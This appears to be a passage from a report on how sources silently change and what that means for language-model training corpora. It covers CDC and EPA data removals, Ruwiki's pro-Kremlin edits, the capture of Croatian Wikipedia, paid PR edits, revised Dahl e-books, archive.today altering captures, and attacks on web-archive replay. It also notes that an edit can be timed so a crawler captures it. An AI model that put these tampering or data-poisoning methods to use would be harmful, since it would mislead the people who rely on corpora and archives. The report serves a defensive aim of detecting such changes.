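Some CDC datasets stayed online but stopped receiving new data. AJMC's *Unexplained Pauses Hit Nearly Half of Monthly-Updated CDC Databases, Raising Transparency Concerns* (2026) summarises a study of 82 databases that the CDC had updated at least monthly. By 28 October 2025, 38 of them had fallen out of date without notice, including 33 that concerned vaccination. Only one had resumed updates by 2 December. A model trained on such a database could treat old vaccination figures as current, although a pause isn't a silent revision because it leaves existing records unchanged.

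Removals continued in 2026. Yoder's *Energy Department removes more than 1,600 webpages from public website* (2026) reports that the department took down advice for energy consumers in July without explaining why. Global Biodefense's *Federal Health Data Takes Biggest Hit* (2026) describes a tracker that counted nearly 400 deleted or altered government datasets by August, about 40 percent of them related to public health. That total combines deletions with alterations, so it is not comparable with the CDC's 203 removals.

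The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made several changes in the same period. Mulkey's *EPA’s cancer-risk data has gone dark* (2026) reports that the agency's latest air pollution release lacks the estimates of cancer risk. An omission from a new release is not a silent revision either. On 9 September the agency also removed several existing pages about a 2016 study of fracking and drinking water, according to EDGI's *EPA Removes Study on Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing From Website* (2026).

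The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) monitors federal websites by comparing stored versions of each page. EDGI's *EPA’s Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026) shows the EPA's climate research homepage from 8 September beside the page that had replaced it by 10 September, with removed text in red and new text in green. Because EDGI captured the page frequently, it could date the change to within two days.

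The EPA also plans to retire its web archive on 31 December 2026. Jacobs (2026), in *EPA quietly “decommissioning” its web archive*, notes that the Biden administration tried to close the archive in 2022 because of its cost. After the closure, anyone who wants to see an old EPA page will depend more on archives outside the agency.

### The government's grounds and the missing log

The government defended its changes to health web pages in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Memorandum in Support of Defendants’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Its lawyers argued that the executive order required the changes and that agencies must carry out the president's lawful orders. They added that no statute requires HHS to keep its web pages fixed "in amber". They read federal information laws as regulating the quality of what an agency publishes and how it publishes it, but leaving the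 agency to decide what to publish and whether to add a statement of policy.

An elected administration can reasonably choose the terms its agencies use in new publications. It has a weaker case for changing a column heading in a table from 2022, because the heading also describes how the department collected the data, including which question people answered in 2021.

Freilich and Kesselheim object to the new label itself. *US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January*, by Collins, quotes their view that the label "degrades the quality of the information". But their complaint about the missing log does not depend on anyone's view of sex and gender. Freilich told The Journalist's Resource, "I just plead for transparency," and said she did not expect the removed data to return.

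Agencies could follow the order and still log what they did. All but eight of the 114 altered datasets involved the switch from "gender" to "sex", so at least seven of the 15 with a logged or otherwise indicated change did too. Bates objected mainly to the process. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies’ Webpages, Data* quotes him describing officials as "acting first and thinking later".

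When the agencies restored pages under the February order, they also added a notice that called the content "extremely inaccurate". The doctors challenged the notice, but Bates ruled that they had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue over it. Readers of a page with the notice can still see the original text and learn that the current administration rejects it, whereas an unlogged change to a column heading removes the original and gives readers no sign that the agency objected to it.

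### What a change log should contain

Freilich and Kesselheim want agencies to track versions so that anyone can see what changed, when and why. A useful log would also let readers recover the earlier version. The table shows a possible full entry for the veterans' table.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 2, 5 March 2025, replacing version 1 from 2022 |
| Parts changed | Title, description and one column heading |
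| Old and new wording | "Gender" replaced with "Sex" |
| Figures | A statement that none changed, or each old figure beside the new one |
| Meaning of the column | The database field behind the figures, and whether it contains sex at birth or gender identity |
| Reason | Compliance with the executive order, or correction of a wrong label |
| Responsibility | The office that approved the change |
| Earlier version | A link to the 2022 table, with its hash |

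The entry on the column's meaning matters most to a researcher because it would show whether the department had corrected a label or misdescribed the data. The CDC study recommends that agencies display a paused database's current status, the reason for the pause, the next expected update and the conditions for resuming.

Data.gov's format makes it difficult to include even a short change-log entry. In a later catalogue record for the veterans' table, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) gave an issue date and a modification date but no version number or note of changes. A crawler that collected only these records would miss any change log the department kept on its own site.

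### Comparing versions instead of trusting dates

Freilich and Kesselheim found the changes without special access, using a public catalogue, archived copies and a word processor. A developer could automate the same comparison for thousands of datasets. It would also detect changes to the numbers if somebody had saved the data file as well as the page describing it. The main obstacle is that many datasets had no archived copy, although volunteer groups and libraries have since saved a large number of them.

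A developer who relied on the change logs would have missed 99 of the 114 altered datasets.

Modification dates were little better, since all 232 datasets had one within the study period but 118 had no substantial change in wording. Later dates from the Department of Veterans Affairs are even less informative. The records for the veterans' table and a companion table by race from the Department of Veterans Affairs (2022) both now have a modification date of 11 August 2026. An earlier catalogue page for the race table, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *FY 2021 Total Number of Veterans* (2022), gave 28 November 2022, and its surviving text matches the current description.

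The same August date appears on the Department of Veterans Affairs' *FY 2021_NCVAS Vet Pop Gender Over Time Data For State Summaries* (2023), which still has "Gender" in its title. The department or its software probably put the date on many tables at once. A developer can't use the date to tell the relabeled table from the one that kept its old label.

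## Rewritten encyclopedias and updated e-books

Wikipedia automatically keeps the kind of log that the federal health datasets lacked. Every article has a page history, which lists each saved version (a revision) with its number, its time and the account that made it. Anyone can open an old revision or compare two of them. But a training corpus usually contains the text of one revision without the history, so a model may be trained on changed text with no record of the change.

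### Ruwiki, a Russian copy of Wikipedia

In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched an online encyclopedia called Ruwiki. It started as a copy, or fork, of Russian Wikipedia, and its editors then changed articles to conform to Russian law. Wikipedia's licence allows forks if they credit the source and indicate that they have made changes.

Ruwiki is an altered copy of Russian Wikipedia, whose own articles did not change. It is therefore a silent revision only for someone who mistakes it for the original. A corpus developer could easily make that mistake because most of the text is identical.

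Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, looked up 1,925,452 Russian Wikipedia articles on Ruwiki, using data from May to September 2023. They could not simply compare the current text on the two sites, because Wikipedia's volunteers had kept editing after Ruwiki made its copy, and many of the differences would have come from those edits.

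Instead, the researchers used the revision numbers. For each article, they took Ruwiki's latest revision and searched for it in Wikipedia's page history. If they found it, the Ruwiki article was an exact copy of a Wikipedia revision. Otherwise, a Ruwiki editor had changed the article, and the researchers went back through Ruwiki's page history to the last revision that both sites had. Only Ruwiki's editors had made the changes between that shared revision and Ruwiki's latest one.

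They found that 97.33 percent of the articles were exact copies. Another 17,745 (0.92 percent) were unavailable on Ruwiki, which had deleted them or limited access to them. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles (1.75 percent), many of them only in their tags, references, images or formatting. About 18,500 articles (0.96 percent) had changes in the text.

The articles that Ruwiki changed received about 9.6 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views, ten times their share of the articles. They had also been more contentious on Wikipedia, where editors had undone edits to them almost twice as often as edits to the articles that Ruwiki left alone.

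Checking random articles would be an inefficient way to find this. A sample of 100 would have about a 62 percent chance of including at least one article with changed text. But Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5 percent of the articles that the researchers' software linked to both Ukraine and Russia, so a developer who checked three of those would almost certainly have found a change.

### What Ruwiki's editors changed

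To sort the changes by subject, Trokhymovych and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini summarise the edits to each article in at most 40 words. A clustering program put similar summaries into eight groups, which GPT-4o-mini then named and described. The table gives the final shares for the 30,599 articles the researchers classified.

| Type of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Moving occupied territory from Ukraine to Russia | 24.19% |
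| Updating metadata and removing outdated references | 18.24% |
| Adding labels to pages on places and culture, such as age ratings | 11.77% |
| Replacing terms for the war, such as "invasion" | 11.24% |
| Removing notices that advised editors to be careful | 10.37% |
| Changing descriptions of sanctions | 8.23% |
| Adding tags about Russian law to pages on medicines | 5.32% |
| Changing pages on LGBT rights and history | 0.48% |
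| Other changes | 10.16% |

The groups about territory, war terms and sanctions make up about 44 percent. At first only 78.1 percent of the summaries fitted their group, and this rose to 92 percent after GPT-4o-mini reassigned the misfits. However, the same model wrote the summaries, named the groups and judged the fit, so the 92 percent shows that its answers were consistent but is weaker evidence that they were right.

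Simple counts support the main finding, though. Ruwiki's editors put 621 articles into a new category for villages of the Donetsk People's Republic, the name Russia uses for a Ukrainian region it partly occupies. They removed 920 articles from a category for temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine. The references they deleted linked most often to Ukrainian government websites, and the ones they added linked most often to websites of the Russian government or the administrations of occupied areas.

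One of the altered articles describes Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta. Its first sentence originally placed the bay in the Kherson region of Ukraine. The altered version places it in the Kherson region of Russia and is otherwise identical.

A change to the article on Vladimir Samokish, a Russian politician, is harder to notice. According to the original, the European Union, the United States, Britain and other countries had sanctioned him because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's version still lists the sanctions but leaves out the reason. The new sentence is true, so a fact-checker would pass it, but comparing it with the shared revision shows that an essential fact is missing.

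Some changes were harmless. In the article on the television quiz *Svoya igra*, an editor replaced "Sundays" with "weekends" in the broadcast schedule. The 33,664 edited articles therefore include some that Ruwiki's editors did not distort.

The timing of the edits suggests that some of Ruwiki's editors were employees. In August 2023, 53 percent of Ruwiki edits fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC (11:00 to 20:00 in Moscow), compared with 40 percent on Russian Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that the difference could also arise because Wikipedia's Russian-speaking editors are spread over more time zones.

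The study covers only Ruwiki's first months and leaves out articles that its editors wrote from scratch. Medeyko has announced plans to train language models on Ruwiki. Other developers may include its pages in a multilingual corpus unknowingly, through an ordinary web crawl, even if they take their official copy of Wikipedia from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

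Between about 2011 and 2020, a small group controlled Croatian Wikipedia and rewrote articles to suit the Croatian far right. Its leaders were administrators, who are volunteers with the power to block other editors and delete or lock pages. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's 2021 assessment, quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the group consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

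The best-known example is the Wikipedia article on Jasenovac, a camp run by the Ustase, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, note that the English, German, French and Spanish editions described it as a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the much lower death tolls claimed by known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' estimates.

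Wikipedia's public page history recorded each of these edits, so this was not silent revision on Wikipedia itself. A copy of the Jasenovac article from 2018 is authentic, so it would pass a developer's checks of its hash, date and source even though its content is false.

### Why the edit history did not prevent it

The history was enough for outsiders to notice the problem early. In *Croatian Wikipedia*, a report for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, Smallbones (2021) dates the first complaints from editors to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. But the community did not ban Kubura, the leading administrator, from all Wikimedia projects until November 2020.

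A page history shows what an editor changed, but someone still has to reverse the change and keep it reversed. On Croatian Wikipedia, administrators could undo any correction and block the person who made it. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed an editor who remembered an administrator blocking someone for pointing out the site's far-right bias, on the grounds that this was hate speech. Another editor said that administrators watched the public log of recent changes and repeatedly deleted edits on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style.

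The administrators were also hard to remove. Croatian Wikipedia had no written procedure for revoking an administrator's powers and no formal policy on blocking. Members of the group rigged elections with sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that one person runs under different names.

A page history lists accounts, so it can't show that five of them belong to one person. On Wikipedia, only a few trusted users called checkusers can see the technical data, such as internet addresses, that might reveal this. The group had installed two checkusers of its own. According to a steward, a volunteer with powers across all editions, one of them fabricated data to clear a member of the group during an investigation. The group also made decisions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, which left no trace in any page history.

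The remaining remedy was to appeal to the wider Wikimedia community through a public discussion called a request for comment, but this failed for years. The Foundation's head of trust and safety told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks" in time.

The anonymous outside expert who wrote the Foundation's assessment partly blamed a 2003 decision to give Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers each their own Wikipedia, separate from the older Serbo-Croatian one, even though the three groups can understand one another. Editors then sorted themselves by political view, which left fewer people on each site to object to a slanted article. The expert recommended choosing administrators jointly and considering whether to reunite the sites fully.

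Kharazian and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, since Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedia came out of the same split and nobody captured them. A small community alone does not explain the outcome either, because Bosnian Wikipedia had only 44 active editors a month, against 181 on the Croatian edition. They argue that the Bosnian edition had too few readers to be an attractive target. Serbian Wikipedia was as attractive as the Croatian one, but its founders gave administrator rights to anybody who stayed for a month, which made the group politically mixed, and it adopted detailed rules for removing administrators.

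This theory fits the cases, but it rests on 15 interviews, nine of them with Croatian and Serbian editors, and the researchers developed it after the outcome was known. Serbian Wikipedia also started with more editors, 318 a month, and had more speakers to recruit from. Whether or not the theory is right, the existence of a page history is poor evidence that anyone independent is correcting the pages, and it is worth it for developers to check whether a language edition has a working way to remove its administrators.

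### Paid edits for governments and companies

Many more people watch articles on English Wikipedia, so someone who wants to change one usually has to be discreet. The Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British non-profit newsroom, reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had hired intermediaries to edit articles without disclosing who was paying them.

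TBIJ's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* draws on interviews with six former Portland employees involved in some of the work. They said Qatar, a client, had asked for changes so that readers would not immediately see the worst criticism. The Jerusalem Post dates Portland's contract to 2013, after Qatar had won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup and reports of migrant workers' deaths had begun to spread.

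The edits to Qatar's article were mostly small. They qualified negative press coverage or placed it beneath more favourable material, and obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told TBIJ that professionals prefer small changes because such changes tend to last longer. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), he adds that these edits seem credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable".

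Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages* dates the alleged edits to between 2016 and 2024. It attributes many of those made before 2021 to a company called Web3 Consulting, but Portland denies having a relationship with that company. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to TBIJ's questions.

The page history proves which sentences an account moved or softened, and when, but it provides almost no evidence that Portland arranged the edits for a client. That claim depends on former employees who spoke anonymously. In archival terms, the text's integrity is easy to check, but its identity is incomplete because readers don't know who was behind the account.

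*The Signpost* reported in 2020 that accounts apparently connected to the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had tried to remove his conviction for soliciting a minor from his Wikipedia article, which may have made it easier for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to accept his donations. Emails later released by the US Congress show that Epstein recruited reputation management firms to clean up the article (The Signpost, 2026). The firms planned and made the edits and sent him progress reports.

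Exposing an edit can get it reversed quickly. The TBIJ investigation also covered edits to the article on AGRA, an organisation that promotes a "green revolution" in African farming. According to The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026), the article returned to its earlier form after TBIJ published its findings. But reverting a Wikipedia article does not change copies that developers have already made. If a crawler or snapshot captures an edit that lasts only a few weeks, the edit can remain in a corpus for years, and an attacker could time an edit to be captured.

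### E-books that change after purchase

A seller can change an e-book after somebody has bought it by replacing the file on the customer's device. In 2009 Amazon went further and deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the company that had uploaded the book did not hold the rights. Amazon refunded the buyers and later apologised.

In February 2023 *The Daily Telegraph* reported that the publisher Puffin had made hundreds of changes to the latest editions of children's books by Roald Dahl, who died in 1990. In *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, Augustus Gloop was described as "enormous" instead of "enormously fat". The Cloud-Men in *James and the Giant Peach* became Cloud-People. Puffin also added passages, including a line in *The Witches* explaining that women may wear wigs for many good reasons.

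Puffin had reviewed the texts with the Roald Dahl Story Company, which manages the author's works, and Inclusive Minds, a group that advises on children's books. The company said it wanted all children to keep enjoying the stories, and described the changes as small and carefully considered. It also said that publishers often review the language of older books when they reprint them. Critics, including the novelist Salman Rushdie, called the changes censorship.

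A week after the first report, Puffin announced that it would also keep the older texts in print. It planned to publish 17 titles as *The Roald Dahl Classic Collection* later that year, so that readers could choose between the versions. But *The Times* reported at about the same time that e-books people had already bought were updating automatically to the new wording. Readers who had turned automatic updates off could keep the old file, but everyone else's was replaced before they could choose.

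The new editions of Dahl's books had a notice on the copyright page saying that the publisher regularly reviewed the language. The notice did not list the changes, so a reader could learn that somebody had revised the book but not which sentences Dahl had written. That falls between an announced correction and a silent revision, though it was much closer to a silent revision for owners of older e-books whose text changed without a message.

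The "older text" may itself be a revision. In the 1964 edition of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, the Oompa-Loompas were African pygmies. Dahl rewrote them in the early 1970s after criticism, and the classic edition follows his revision. A developer who wants an authentic copy of the book therefore has to specify an edition. The 1964 text, Dahl's revised text and Puffin's 2023 text can all be authentic if each carries its date and the name of whoever revised it.

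### What each medium leaves behind

| Medium | Evidence that remains | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | Every public revision, with its time and account | Who operates or pays the account |
| Ruwiki article | The last revision shared with Russian Wikipedia, and Ruwiki's own page history | What Ruwiki's new articles omit, since they have no original |
| E-book | An old file that escaped the update, or a printed copy | When the file changed on each device, and who approved each change |

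Wikipedia keeps the most complete record of its changes, but the record has gaps. When administrators delete an article, its history also disappears from public view. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes downloadable copies of the full edit history, so a developer who has kept an old copy can check what has since been removed. Readers can also check an article's references, but only if the cited pages survive unaltered. That concern contributed to English Wikipedia's decision to stop relying on the web archive archive.today.

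Ruwiki was unusually easy to check because it had kept Wikipedia's revision numbers. A less careful fork could discard them, and researchers would then have to guess which of an article's many revisions it had copied. If they guessed wrong, they would blame the fork for edits that Wikipedia's volunteers had made.

To detect a silent revision in an e-book, someone has to find two versions of the file, or a file and a printed copy, and compare the full text. Journalists did this for Roald Dahl's books because millions of people know them, but nobody is likely to do it for an obscure history textbook.

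### Which version a corpus would keep

Near-duplicate removal treats most of these changes like the one-word edit to the flood article. Suppose Ruwiki's editors replace two neighbouring words in a 300-word article to move a town from Ukraine to Russia. The two versions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.96, so the MinHash settings of the Japanese corpus would almost certainly match them. If the crawler had visited Ruwiki last, a developer who keeps the newer capture would keep the version that places the town in Russia.

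If the article had only 60 words, the same edit would reduce the similarity to 0.81 and the chance of a match to about 42 percent. Both versions would remain more often than not, and the model would learn from two nearly identical articles that put the same village in different countries.

When Ruwiki has copied a Wikipedia article without changing it, a deduplication program may keep Ruwiki's copy and delete Wikipedia's. A developer who later removes everything from Ruwiki would then lose the article altogether. Removing Ruwiki before deduplication avoids this.

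MinHash barely detects when criticism is moved further down a page, as in the edits for Qatar. Moving one paragraph in a 3,000-word article breaks up about 12 of the 2,996 fragments, at the places where the text was cut and rejoined, so the similarity stays above 0.99. Because MinHash almost ignores the order of the fragments, it would treat the two versions as the same article, even though readers of the second reach the criticism much later.

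Books match just as easily. A 30,000-word novel with 100 separate one-word changes has a similarity of about 0.97 to its earlier edition. But a file in an e-book collection may have no capture date, and a rule that keeps the newest copy then has to use the date on the file. An old edition converted to a new format last year could count as newer than the 2023 text, and the rule would then keep the old edition.

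## Altered copies inside web archives

Freilich and Kesselheim could compare old and new federal health datasets because the Wayback Machine had kept the old ones. Their method works only if nobody had altered those copies. In February 2026, editors of English Wikipedia discovered that some copies in another large web archive, archive.today, had been altered.

### The dispute between archive.today and a blogger

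archive.today, which also uses addresses such as archive.is and archive.ph, saves a web page when a user asks it to. An anonymous operator has run the site since 2012. Journalists and fact-checkers use it partly because its captures often include the full text of articles behind paywalls.

In August 2023 the Finnish blogger Jani Patokallio wrote on his blog, Gyrovague, about who might run Archive.today. According to *Wikipedia Deprecates Archive.today After Its Owner Seemingly Launched a Targeted DDoS Campaign*, little of what he found was new and he probably did not identify the real owner. But when the FBI subpoenaed a domain registrar for the owner's identity in late 2025, some news reports about the subpoena cited his post.

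In early January 2026, someone using the name "Nora" complained to Gyrovague's hosting company that the post was defamatory and contained extensive personal data. The company left the post online. The operator also asked Patokallio to take it down temporarily.

Around 11 January, archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to attack the blog Gyrovague. According to heise online's *Archive.today*, the site had hidden a script on its CAPTCHA page, a test to keep out automated programs. The script made each visitor's browser send a request to Gyrovague every 300 milliseconds. Flooding a website with requests from many computers is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

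An editor mentioned the script on a Wikipedia discussion page on 5 February, and two days later volunteers opened a request for comment on what to do about links to the archive. At first they mainly discussed whether it was safe to send readers there.

### How editors showed that captures had changed

Evidence of tampering emerged on 18 February, according to Mitchsavl's report for *The Signpost*, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* reports that editors noticed a changed name in archive.today's captures of someone else's blog post, which Patokallio had referred to in an article about the attack. "Jani Patokallio" had replaced "Nora", so he seemed to have written comments there. In some captures of social media pages, his name reportedly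 also replaced that of the account the archive had used to sign in.

The operator could reverse these changes at any time, and later did. Editors therefore needed copies that the operator did not control. One editor posted links in the discussion to archived copies of the altered pages. Megalodon, a Japanese web archive, holds captures from 19 and 20 February of archive.today pages that contain Patokallio's name.

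Those captures are good evidence of what archive.today displayed on those two days. They do not show whether the operator edited the stored files or set the site to swap the names whenever it displayed a page, and they do not rule out an intruder. But the site was attacking Patokallio at the same time, so the operator is by far the most likely culprit. Neither Mitchsavl nor Tom's Hardware reports any explanation from the operator for the changed names.

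### Wikipedia's decision and the case for keeping the links

More than 200 English Wikipedia editors took part in the discussion, which closed on 20 February with a decision to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports more than 695,000 such links on around 400,000 pages.

The main objection was that many sources survive nowhere else. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that editors could not replace 15 percent of the links, which would be about 104,000. The opening statement of the request for comment, reproduced in *archive today is directing a ddos attack against my blog*, also said many people believed archive.today was harder to censor than some of its rivals.

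One editor argued in the comments under Mitchsavl's report that there was only one known case of tampering, in unusual circumstances, and that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after someone reported it. According to the dates in Mitchsavl's report, the discussion closed at least a day after someone reported the tampering. Mitchsavl had already warned in a reply to another editor that an operator willing to alter captures in a personal dispute might also use an automated tool to alter large parts of the archive.

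Most of archive.today's captures are probably intact, but an outsider has no way to tell which ones. The captures can still provide leads, such as the headline and date a researcher needs to find a printed copy. Some editors suggested copying the captures to Wikipedia's own platform and removing the scripts. That would prevent further changes but preserve any the operator had already made.

French Wikipedia followed the English decision. An administrator on Meta-Wiki, the wiki for coordinating all the Wikimedia projects, refused to block the site everywhere because too many wikis used it.

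### Capture, index and replay

Most web archives do not store a picture of a page as a reader saw it, though a few services add a screenshot. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process, which has three stages.

The first is capture. A crawler takes an address from a queue, requests the page and writes the server's reply to a file, usually in the WARC format that Common Crawl also uses. It then adds the page's links to the queue. Images, style sheets and scripts have their own addresses, so the crawler fetches them separately and sometimes much later.

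The index then records which addresses the archive holds, when it captured them and where each stored response is.

When somebody asks to see an archived page, the replay software finds the capture closest to the requested time, rewrites its links to point to the archive's copies instead of the live web, and usually adds a banner. The reader's browser then requests each image and script, and the archive returns whichever capture of that file is closest in time to the page.

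A replayed page can combine files saved at many different times. One archived NASA page on carbon dioxide needs 223 files besides the page itself. In a 2018 capture of NPR's homepage, the archive saved the logo three minutes after the text, and for other pages the gap can be years.

archive.today works differently. It was the only one of the 17 archives in the study that did not use WARC files, and it did not let users download the response it had originally received.

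### How replay changes a page that nobody edited

Aturban and colleagues found many captures that looked different from one visit to the next for technical reasons. The table gives some of their examples.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| A script chooses content at random | A 2013 capture of the US Fish and Wildlife Service's website displayed three different header images over six months |
| The archive fills a gap | A 2014 page from a music site lacked an image on 17 November 2017; the archive then fetched it from the live web, and the page displayed it the next day |
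| The nearest available capture changes | A request for a church's page from August 2008 later led to a 2009 capture with different content |
| The replay software improves | CNN's homepage, as captured from November 2016 onwards, did not display properly for about four years, until the Internet Archive upgraded its software |
| An outside service alters the reply | Perma.cc's network provider disguised email addresses to prevent spam, and did so differently each time |

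The church example matters most to someone collecting text, because a developer who requests the 2008 page and saves it under that date would have the 2009 text. The developer can prevent this mistake by checking the capture time of the page the archive returns.

### Changing the display from outside

In *Rewriting History* (2017), Ada Lerner, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington showed that an outsider could deliberately exploit replay. They tested this on a 2011 capture of the Reuters homepage, which had used content from another domain, projecthaile.com. Nobody owned that domain by the time of the test, so the researchers bought it and used it to replace headlines and images in the capture for everyone who viewed it in the Wayback Machine. They then switched off the attack, which had left the stored capture unchanged.

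They found three kinds of weakness. In the first, which the Reuters test used, a script creates a link only when the page runs, so the replay software fails to rewrite it and the browser loads content from the live web. The second involves frames, sections of a page that come from another website. A browser normally stops a frame from changing the page around it, but this protection fails when the archive serves both from its own domain. The third involves files the archive never captured. Whoever owns a missing file's address can publish a new file there and have the archive save it, which inserts it into the old page.

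Lerner and colleagues reported that a large fraction of archived pages had at least one of these weaknesses. In most cases, though, only the owner of a particular domain could exploit them.

The researchers told the Internet Archive about the attacks before publishing. The archive added an instruction telling browsers not to load content from outside the archive, which blocks many attacks of the first kind. It also introduced a feature that shows when each part of a page was captured, so an expert can spot a 2017 image in a 2011 page. But Aturban and colleagues noted in 2023 that live content could still get into archived pages in several ways.

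More recent work describes attacks in which the original publisher plays a larger role. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested eight archiving services and found weaknesses in all of them. In some attacks, publishers plant code in their pages before an archive captures them, then use it to change what the captures display later. In others, the publisher's server recognises the archive's crawler and sends it a different page from the one ordinary readers get. The response is then already misleading when the archive receives it, and a hash can only show that it has not changed since.

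Megalodon, which holds the evidence against archive.today, was one of the eight. In January 2025, its operators restricted what captured pages could do. archive.today removes a page's interactive features, which gives outside attackers fewer features to exploit but doesn't protect the page from archive.today's own operator.

### Why repeated hashes do not match

Running fixity checks on the pages an archive displays is an obvious way to catch it altering its captures. Aturban and colleagues tested this on 16,627 captures from 17 public archives. They replayed each capture 39 times between November 2017 and January 2019 and computed one combined hash for the page and all its embedded files, leaving out banners and other material that the archives were known to add.

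Across repeated replays, 88.45 percent of the captures gave at least two different hashes, and about 16 percent of all captures gave a new one every time. For the Internet Archive, the share with more than one hash was slightly higher, at 92.4 percent. WebCite was the most consistent archive, partly because it saved few scripts and so reproduced many pages badly.

A single changed file is enough to make a combined hash fail. The average page in the study had 42 embedded files. If the page and each embedded file independently had a 99 percent chance of being unchanged on the next replay, the combined hash would match only about 65 percent of the time.

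For archive.today, 1,379 of 1,396 captures produced more than one hash, mainly because the site kept switching between its own domain names in the links. Someone monitoring the site by comparing hashes would have received an alarm for nearly every page, and could not have told from the alarm alone whether a name in the page's text had been changed.

These figures overstate the problem for a developer who only wants text, since a different header image does not affect the words of an article. Hashing only the replayed text would ignore such differences, but it would still flag harmless changes to the text, such as the disguised email addresses.

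### Hashing the stored response

Developers should therefore hash the response the archive stored, before any replay software processes it. Ordinary hashes work well on WARC files. A developer who downloads these files from Common Crawl can hash each stored response on arrival, then extract the text and hash that separately. If the stored response still matches its original hash a year later but the extracted text does not, the extraction software is probably responsible.

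This is harder with the Wayback Machine, because the Internet Archive does not generally let the public download the WARC files behind it. It offers an unmodified version of many captures and publishes hashes of the stored responses. But compression affects these hashes, so two crawling programs can produce different hashes for the same page. Some other archives alter even the version they offer as unmodified.

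Relying on a hash that an archive publishes for its own holdings also requires trusting the archive, since archive.today's operator could have replaced a published hash as easily as a name. To reduce this risk, an archive audit standard from 2007 recommends storing hashes separately from the content. Signed captures also address this problem, but few archives provide them.

In 2018, the American television host Joy-Ann Reid, who had earlier apologised for old blog posts about LGBT people, said that someone had tampered with her blog, its archived versions or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) points out that the Archive would have had a stronger case if an independent service could have confirmed that the captures had not changed.

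### Captures that go missing

An archive can also lose captures when it moves. Four of the 17 archives changed hosts during the 14 months in which Aturban and colleagues replayed captures. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) followed these moves and counted a capture as missing if its address, capture time or status code did not match at the new location. One collection moved twice, and its captures were unreachable for part of the time.

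In 2026 a much larger loss came from publishers that blocked the Internet Archive from capturing their pages. It is the world's largest web archive, with more than 900 billion pages in the Wayback Machine by January 2025. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, *The New York Times* began a "hard block" in late 2025.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that 241 sites were blocking the Archive's crawler. On 20 May, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) named the newspaper chains McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing among those restricting the Archive's access. heise online's *Fighting AI training* puts the total at 382 news sites in May, more than 50 percent above January. Most of them are local and regional papers owned by five American media groups.

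### The publishers' reasons and the Archive's reply

Publishers fear that AI companies will use the Internet Archive to get articles they cannot take from the newspapers directly. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes the *Times* as saying that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies, without authorization. The concern has some basis, since a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis cited by The Next Web found data from the Archive in major AI training datasets. Several publishers are also suing AI companies over their use of news articles, so they have a reason to close any other route to the text.

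However, no publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told reporters that it has controls to prevent automated bulk downloads. His Techdirt article *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) sets out the Archive's position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compares blocking the Archive to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. Its article, republished by Techdirt as *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026), argues that an archived page is often the only record of how a story first appeared.

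Both sides have a reasonable case. The publishers object to what outsiders can do with the captures, while the Archive's defenders mostly object to losing them. An archive could in principle make captures now and keep them closed to the public for some years.

WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* still allows the Internet Archive's crawler to visit, but keeps its articles out of the Archive's API and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public pages. If the Archive has kept those captures, somebody could use them to settle a later dispute. When a publisher blocks the crawler altogether, the Archive has no capture to check.

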